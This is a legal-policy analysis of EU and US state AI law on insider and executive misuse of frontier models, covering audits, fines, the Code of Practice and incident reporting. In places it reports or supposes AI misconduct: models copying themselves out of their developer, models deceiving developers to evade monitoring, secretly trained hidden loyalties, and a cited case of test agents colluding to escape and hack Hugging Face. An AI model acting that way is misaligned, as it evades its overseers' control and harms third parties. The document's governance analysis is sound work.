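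### Alerts, requests and evaluations

Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires a majority to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

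Members of the panel may not work for an AI provider, which keeps them independent but also means they see little of what happens inside one. They can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if a third of the panel agrees, but the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel can also hold hearings, but the Commission must list the participants on its website, so hearings are poorly suited to employees who want to talk about their company's leaders without being identified.

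The Commission can act without an alert. Under Article 91, it can send a provider a request for information, which may cover the documents the company has to keep and anything else needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office could in principle ask a developer to list every period in which it had switched off usage logging, on the ground that the Office needs the list to judge the company's security. The British and American institutes could have asked for the same list, but the developer would have been free to refuse.

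The weakness of Article 91 is that the AI Office can request information only from the company, not from individual employees such as an administrator who switched off logging. The people legally authorised to represent the company must supply the information, although their lawyers may do it for them. At most companies these people include the chief executive or report to him, so he could influence what officials learn about his own use of the company's models.

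Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API, which lets software send the model prompts and receive its answers. It can also ask for "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

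These evaluations resemble the tests that UK AISI and CAISI run, except that a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Article 92 gives access to the model but does not mention records of who has used it. Source code might conceivably show that someone had built a way to bypass the logs, but an official who wants the records themselves has to request them from the company's own representatives under Article 91.

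Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. Officials can learn a good deal from such meetings, and the Commission regards its less formal "technical compliance dialogues" as a preferred first step. The article does not let officials choose which employees attend. The Commission later set out more detailed procedures in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, but an implementing regulation cannot create a power of entry that the Act does not contain.

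### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider change its conduct, and a provider that ignores the request faces a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to meet its general duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

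The clause that lets the Commission order developers to comply with their duties covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. If a developer's protection against insiders is too weak, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model and find a systemic risk before it can order better controls. Such an order might require usage logs that no executive can switch off, which would be one of the more useful things the AI Office could do about leadership risk. Making the company withdraw the model from the market would do very little, because the company could still run it on its own computers.

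Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaches a duty, gives false information, ignores a requested measure, or refuses to supply information or access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusals, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

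If a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros in the previous year refused to hand over its internal access logs, the Commission could fine it up to 600 million euros. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission would first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It would then weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the refusal and any relevant commitments, and would probably settle on less than the maximum. The company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

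The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so fast-growing companies face a lower maximum relative to their current turnover. If the same developer had earned only 7 billion euros the year before, its maximum fine would be 210 million euros.

More importantly for leadership risk, the company pays any fine, and the Act gives the Commission no power to fine, suspend or remove its chief executive. A chief executive who is hiding a serious abuse may well prefer a fine that falls on shareholders to a disclosure that could send him to prison. EU banking law, by contrast, lets the European Central Bank remove a member of a large bank's management body who no longer meets the legal requirements for the post.

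### Inspections and interviews

Articles 91 to 93 also do not give officials the right to enter a building, copy records on the spot or question an employee. The Commission has long had these powers in competition law, where Regulation 1/2003 lets its inspectors enter a company's premises and, with a judge's permission, the homes of its directors and staff. They can copy records, seal rooms and ask employees to explain facts and documents, and the Commission can interview anyone who consents.

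In 2023 the Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances, which it suspected of taking part in a cartel. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors noticed, and the Commission fined the company 15.9 million euros in 2024. If the Commission had only requested the messages in writing, none of its staff would have been there to see that some were missing.

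The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines. Inspectors can also require a company to explain its algorithms and IT systems. Christoph considers this law the closest precedent for how the AI Office might work. He notes that within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, but adds that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition enforcement.

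In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office its own power to carry out inspections. Officials may enter a company's premises in the Union, examine and copy data, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, where necessary, the police. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

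However, this power covers AI systems, not models. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that generates its answers. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus did not change the articles on model providers.

| Power | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act: models | AI Act: developers' own systems |
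|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises in the Union | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since 2026 |
| Question staff on site | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since 2026 |
| Maximum fine for a main breach (share of turnover) | 10% | 6% | 3% | 3%, or 7% for prohibited practices |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since 2026 |

An official who suspects a breach of Article 55 therefore has no right to enter a developer's office, but a colleague investigating a chatbot built on the same model does. The colleague's findings could perhaps be useful in both cases, because the Omnibus allows the AI Office to use the information for the purposes of the whole AI Act. The AI Office may also use its powers over systems before it opens a formal investigation, which comes close to Wills's proposal for supervision without prior suspicion.

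The Act's rules for AI systems mostly concern prohibited practices, risky uses such as hiring, and the labelling of AI-generated content. A chief executive's unlogged AI sessions would not obviously breach any of them. Officials must also tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, so it would be hard to defend an inspection of a chatbot that was really a search for evidence about an unreleased model.

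EU inspectors have no right of entry in California or London, where the largest developers do most of their research. They could enter offices in Dublin or Paris and examine files that local staff can open, but the two administrators would probably be in San Francisco.

An employee can also report to the authorities directly. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, so member states must protect the person reporting from dismissal and other retaliation. An engineer in Paris therefore has fairly good protection, but one in San Francisco would have much more trouble enforcing it against an American employer. Either would need reasonable grounds to believe they had seen a breach of the Act, and it is far from obvious whether conduct involving an unreleased model would be one.

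### Research before release and internal use

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads these provisions literally, to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, a company could use its strongest model internally for years without any duty under Article 55, as long as it never released the model.

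Recital 97 exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But its next sentence states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly treats the exemption as unavailable to them. A lawyer could still reply that a model in development does not yet meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and so cannot be one with systemic risk.

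The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take a fairly broad view of what counts as placing a model on the market. They list ordinary ways of doing so, such as offering the model through an API or a chatbot, and add some internal uses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the obligations can apply when a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might well meet this test. An executive's private sessions with a model are hardly essential to any product, but they could affect someone's rights. Because the test concerns the rights of people in the Union, using a model to spy on an official in Brussels would be more likely to bring it under the Act than using it to spy on one in Washington.

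The guidelines also define a model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, when the model learns from most of its data, and to include all the provider's later work on the model, before and after release. The provider has to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout. For a model that the company intends to sell, this duty would therefore cover the months when only employees can use it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The duty to notify the Commission during development supports the Commission's view, since that duty would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and they are least helpful on models that the company never intends to sell.

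Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act generally covers such models too. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". A model normally needs an interface, tools and permissions to be useful inside a company, and these make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts that system into service. The duties for models would then begin when staff start to use the system. Otherwise, he argues, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal tools and exempt the most powerful ones.

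He recognises one real exception, for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. He works out its limits by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product. A small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would probably be exempt, but a model that staff use to improve the company's next product would not.

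The argument about systems is plausible but depends heavily on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out which providers the Act covers, mentions "putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for models. Pistillo calls the application of the Act to internal use an open question. His argument also requires a connection with the Union, such as employees in a European office who use the system, or results that the company uses there. If the hypothetical chief executive stayed in California and kept the results to himself, even this broad interpretation might not cover his sessions.

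He could not easily claim that the sessions were research, since reading a rival's email does not help develop a model. But the company could refuse a request for its logs by saying that the model was still in development. The Commission could fine it for refusing, and the company could challenge the fine in court. A judgment might take years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

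### Misuse by leaders as a systemic risk

Even if the Act covers an internal model, Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it is not clear that misuse by the provider's own leaders is one of them. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

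On a broad reading, a leader's attempt to seize power with AI is a systemic risk. It would threaten public security and fundamental rights, and if Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, it would depend on capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use without excluding any user. Recital 110 lists harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk and notes that such risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle. On this reading, a provider's assessment would be incomplete if it considered hackers and terrorists but not the provider's own executives.

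The narrow reading relies on the term "value chain", which normally runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers. A model that one person runs in secret has not entered that chain. The AI Act also borrows much of its structure from product safety law, which mainly concerns what a product does to the people it reaches. A company's lawyers could add that executives abused their positions long before AI, so the danger is not specific to these models, and that company law and criminal law already deal with it.

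The broad reading seems better for the most serious cases, because a coup would harm society as a whole whether or not the model had customers. Its supporters still have to explain the value-chain condition, but they could argue that it concerns how far harm can spread, and that one user with thousands of copies of a model can spread harm very far. No court has decided the question.

The two readings agree about some cases. An executive who uses an unreleased model to trade on inferences about other companies may commit a crime, but this would not easily count as a systemic risk under either reading, because the harm is too limited. A model that its makers have secretly trained to be loyal to them probably counts under both. Once the company releases the model, every customer who builds on it receives the hidden loyalty, so the risk spreads through the value chain. The AI Office could use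 Article 92 to look for such a loyalty, and the company could not lawfully refuse it access to the model.

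## What the EU Code of Practice asks about insiders and management, July 2025

The AI Act leaves open whether misuse by a company's own leaders is a systemic risk, and it describes the duty to guard against insiders in very general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, covers both subjects at much greater length. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten further commitments for models with systemic risk.

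### Legal effect and signatories

The Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55, or use another method and defend that method to the AI Office. Scholars disagree about how much protection signing gives. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says that signatories who follow the Code get a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming they comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says that the Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU publishes in its Official Journal. The second reading is closer to the wording of the Act, and the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

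The Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the chapter covers. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

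Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but still has to obey the Act. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission judges the methods of companies that did not sign.

### Theft and sabotage by insiders

Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on an attack.

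The Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, and also includes accidental leaks. Its first example is "senior management", followed by senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and models that copy themselves out of the company. The Code therefore treats a company's leaders as a possible threat, at least to the company's security.

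Most of the specific measures protect model weights. Suppose an engineer wants to copy an unreleased model to her own laptop. The company should have run a background check before giving her access, and it should review at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights. It should encrypt the stored weights, keep a register of every device that holds them, and limit how fast data can leave the systems that use them. If she starts to copy the file, an alert should go to a security team. A successful theft would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

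A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase them in as its models become more capable. It does not have to apply any security measures to a model weaker than one anyone can download. That exemption makes sense where the risk is theft, since a thief would gain little.

Sabotage gets less attention. Signatories must check training data for signs of tampering, which could expose an engineer who tries to give a model a hidden loyalty. This check would work less well against a founder who orders it, because the people who check the data work for the founder.

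The measures are weakest against misuse that does not involve moving the model's weights. The stated aim of the security commitment is to limit risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". None of the listed security measures requires a company to record what its employees ask a model to do. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues mention monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, but only as an example of a safety measure that a company might choose. In the hypothetical case of the unlogged sessions, two authorised administrators ran a model on the company's own machines without moving any files, so they would not have triggered an alert.

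One potentially useful measure requires signatories to test the integrity of their personnel periodically, for instance by staging a temptation and watching how employees respond. A company could send its administrators a fake request from an executive to switch off logging, and see whether they comply or report it. The chapter does not specify what the tests should involve, and a chief executive who planned to make such a request himself would have little reason to suggest this test.

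### What Model Reports reveal about internal use

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report is a long account of the model, its risks and the company's safeguards, and the company may redact it only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

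The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also cover the versions in use and explain how their safeguards differ. An official should therefore be able to learn whether researchers have been working with a version that has fewer safeguards than the public one, and whether the company plans to use it to help build the next model. The report must also state the Security Goal and justify any departure from the listed measures.

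Most of this information arrives late, however. If staff use a model for months before its release, the AI Office may not receive the report until the end of that period. The office receives the signatory's safety framework sooner, because the company must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a new model and send an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. But the framework describes general procedures for managing risk, so an official could not tell from it what anyone was doing with a particular model.

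The chapter requires no Model Report for a model that the company never sells. Other commitments do cover such a model, because the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, and not to keep using a model whose systemic risks they find unacceptable. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office would have to ask the company how it reached its conclusion.

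After release, the company must update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must update sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, perhaps because people are using the model in a very different way. An executive's secret use of the model might be such a change, but the employee who writes the update would have to know about it. If she didn't, she could truthfully write that staff use the model for programming and research, and omit the executive's use.

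Providers also have considerable freedom in what they report. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined how the rules work for biological risks. It found that companies' evaluations are hard to compare and focus largely on ordinary public use, with less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give selected users special access. It also found that outsiders can see little of how companies escalate worrying findings. The study does not cover rogue staff, but the same lack of visibility would make it hard for an official to tell what happened after an employee reported something odd about an executive.

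### Outside evaluators

Before release, signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still find nobody qualified. The evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They should also get enough time, which the chapter suggests is 20 business days for most risks. Signatories must attach any available report from the evaluators to their Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

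This arrangement is stricter than an ordinary attestation commissioned by management, because the chapter specifies much of what the evaluators must be able to examine. But the company still chooses the evaluators. They must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on it, which leaves some doubt about whether a small testing firm that earns most of its income from two or three developers would qualify. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

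These evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For controls on staff, the chapter calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company would normally judge that for itself. A large developer with a good security team could therefore have outsiders test every new model for years without any of them checking whether the company would catch a dishonest employee.

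### How Commitment 8 divides responsibility

Commitment 8, which concerns the people who run the company, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company that assigns all four in the recommended way counts as meeting the first of the commitment's three measures.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, or an independent body such as a council |
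| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including through risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

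Under the Code, the head of research, who wants to launch a model, has to manage its risks but should not be the only judge of whether they are acceptable. A colleague who gains less from the launch checks the work, and an auditor tells the board whether the arrangement is effective. Smaller companies may use a simpler version of this arrangement.

Independent researchers look for much the same structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety frameworks on criteria that include a board committee for risk, an executive risk officer with enough resources, and an internal audit function. Because the criteria assess only what a framework contains, a good grade shows that a company has promised to have a risk officer, but is much weaker evidence that the officer could refuse the chief executive.

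The second measure requires boards and executives to ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information matters most for leadership risk, because an auditor needs to see the usage records to notice that some are missing.

Under the third measure, signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter lists possible signs of one: staff can challenge decisions, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company tells them each year about its whistleblower policy. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models. The chapter defines retaliation to include dismissal, bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace.

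This promise would be valuable to an administrator in San Francisco, who may find it hard to use the EU's whistleblower law. But the chapter presents it as one indicator of a healthy culture, so a company could argue that it has met the measure in other ways. The promise also covers only information about systemic risks, so an administrator who reported an executive for reading a rival's email might not qualify. The drafters thought the legal protection was insufficient. In their statement, they urged the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, where staff could communicate anonymously and have the same rights as people who report to national authorities.

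On 28 October 2026, almost three months after gaining the power to enforce these duties, the European Commission published its legal study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study examines how to interpret the commitment and what providers should do first. It concentrates on the measure that divides up responsibility, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and draws on two general principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a rule so that it has practical effect. The study also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for the first.

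The commitment could be stricter towards leaders if it is read for its purpose. The first measure does not expressly stop a chief executive from sitting on, or even chairing, the board committee that oversees risk. But the glossary describes a board's supervisory function as overseeing and monitoring executive decisions, which a committee could hardly do if it were run by the executive it is meant to monitor. No court has ruled on this, but one that gave weight to *effet utile* might well conclude that such a company had not met the commitment.

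### Concentration of power in the list of risks

All of these responsibilities concern "systemic risks", so it matters which risks a company has to consider. Every signatory must assess four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

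Concentration of power is not among them. It appears earlier in the chapter, alongside privacy, the environment and democratic processes, in a longer list of examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks.

A company therefore has to consider concentration of power but may decide that its model poses no such systemic risk. It would decide by comparing the possibility with the Act's definition and with several characteristics that the chapter lists. Some of these fit a coup rather well, such as being hard to reverse, developing quickly, and needing only a few people to set it off. But a company's lawyers could still use the Act's condition about the value chain to argue for leaving out concentration of power.

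For the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability and say which safeguards it would need at each. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable, and it does not have to analyse a risk further if it rules it out. It must still describe in its Model Report how it searched for these other risks. An official could notice that the description never mentions concentration of power and send a formal request for information to find out why.

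The short list reflects a dispute during the drafting. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted to give equal weight to harms to fundamental rights, which providers found harder to estimate and cost. The four compulsory risks are mostly extreme ones. IAPP reported complaints from some members of the European Parliament that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency. A seizure of power by a developer's leaders would have been hard for both sides to classify, because it is both an extreme danger and a threat to rights.

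The four compulsory risks cover some of what a power-hungry executive might do, such as using a model to break into government networks or manipulate ministers. A company that assesses hacking and manipulation properly will have measured how well its model does both. The chapter also suggests examining a model for "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. A developer could use this to test whether its model refuses an illegal instruction from its chief executive. But the company chooses the scenarios, and its staff may find it much easier to write one about a foreign hacker than one about a senior executive at their own company.

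### Whether a board can check the executives

Supporters of Commitment 8 could argue that it already deals with leaders. A board committee supervises the executives who manage the risks, and a board can dismiss a chief executive, which the AI Office cannot do. A risk officer outside the research and product teams checks their work, and an internal auditor reports to the board. To hide a serious abuse, a chief executive would have to deceive or recruit several people whose job is to look for problems. The company must also describe this arrangement to the AI Office, and it risks a fine if it answers a formal request with misleading information. The arrangement costs less than resident inspectors and keeps trade secrets out of government files.

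This argument is quite strong when a single executive acts alone, the board is honest and the auditor has good access, but it is weaker when the leaders act together. Executives usually choose the risk officer, influence her pay and budget, and write most of the papers the board reads. They may also recommend the head of internal audit. The chapter requires the risk officer to have no responsibility for research or products, but it doesn't protect her from dismissal. It also doesn't require board committee members to be independent of management, whereas American stock exchanges generally require this for the audit committees of listed companies.

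Even the directors Anthropic's trust appoints would need a reason to investigate the chief executive. An auditor who reports to the board could give them one if she knew what to examine. But if her annual plan covered the controls on model weights and left out the executives' own use of the models, she could truthfully report that everything she examined was in order.

The German payments company Wirecard had a supervisory board separate from its executives, and a large accounting firm approved its accounts for years. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros of its cash probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days. Reporters at the Financial Times, helped by an insider, had raised doubts long before, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. The regulator therefore did no better than the board, but the case shows how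 long senior managers can deceive a board and an outside auditor, even about something as easy to define as a bank balance.

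## Reporting laws in California and New York, September 2025 to January 2027

In January 2025 the US federal government stopped requiring developers to report on their training runs. California filled part of the gap on 29 September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, effective 1 January 2027. Under both laws, the companies write most of what officials read. California's law also protects employees who report wrongdoing, with a special rule for reports that accuse an officer or director.

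SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. After the veto, he convened a working group to design a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A mid-2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, because the committee thought the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement; Illinois adopted one in 2026 in SB 315. California's developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and how far third parties took part in assessing each model they release.

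### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and any later fine-tuning counts toward it. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds.

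Both thresholds leave gaps that matter for internal use. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that kept its best model to itself and sold little might never reach $500 million in revenue, and would then escape the duties on internal use unless it belonged to a group with higher revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

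Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

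- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under the condition about human oversight, an attack on a power grid can fall within the definition if a model acts by itself, but apparently not if a chief executive personally directs the attack, because a human is then supervising the model. A lawyer could reply that an executive who gives one instruction to thousands of copies of a model does not meaningfully oversee them, and this reply becomes stronger as models work alone for longer. But the list also omits surveillance, persuasion and strategic planning, which would be just as useful to someone trying to seize power.

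### The published framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", California's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, responds to incidents and ensures that its staff follow these procedures. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 is more explicit about internal use than the EU's AI Act.

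The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That includes an engineer who copies a model to sell it or secretly retrains one to be loyal to him, but not someone who only runs the model. A founder could also argue that a change he ordered was authorised.

The company writes its own framework, so it largely decides how much to promise, but breaking a promise in the framework violates the law. If the framework commits the company to logging all internal use of its models, switching off the logs for the chief executive would break the law, whatever he did with the model. This is probably the most direct way SB 53 could apply to the hypothetical case.

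It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact the published text to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must then keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to read that text.

A developer must publish a separate transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use.

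### Incident reports and the unlogged sessions

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. Reports in both states must include whether the incident involved internal use.

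The two laws define an incident in the same way. It is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

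The chief executive's unlogged sessions fit none of these descriptions. Nobody died or was injured, as far as anyone knows. The chief executive and his two administrators got around the company's monitoring, but the model deceived nobody. Even if the board learned everything, the company would have no incident to report in either state. It would probably have none even if he had used the model to break into a regulator's email, although that would be a crime.

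Under the rule on weights, if an engineer stole an unreleased model and sold it to a foreign government, the theft itself would be a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. The EU Code of Practice would probably require the company to report the same theft within five days.

A secret loyalty is a harder case. A company is legally separate from its founder, so a model that hid its loyalty to the founder from the company's security team could well be deceiving its developer. But the company would have to report this only if it discovered the loyalty and concluded that it materially increased the risk of mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale.

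*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident that might not meet the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with safeguards against dangerous cyber activity turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Loss of control alone does not make such an event reportable if nobody is hurt. The incident might count as deception, but a developer could argue that the agents had exploited a technical flaw and deceived no one.

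### Confidential summaries of internal use

Separately from incident reports, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. This duty covers even a model that the company never releases, for which the EU Code would not require a Model Report.

However, officials get only a summary, and SB 53 gives them no specific power to demand the full assessment. The company can also choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York the authorities must agree to any change. A company that has never assessed whether its executives might misuse a model has nothing to summarise on that subject. The statute's only example is a model that circumvents oversight, so companies may concentrate on how models behave and neglect misconduct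 by people.

California restricts access to these summaries to officials with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention the summaries. New York's authorities may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. An official in one state might then notice that a company had described its internal use differently to another state.

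### False statements and penalties

Both laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and require large developers to tell the truth about whether they comply with their frameworks. Both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption could protect a company whose compliance officer wrote a summary without knowing about the unlogged sessions. But the chief executive did know about them, and a court might have to decide whether his knowledge counts as the company's.

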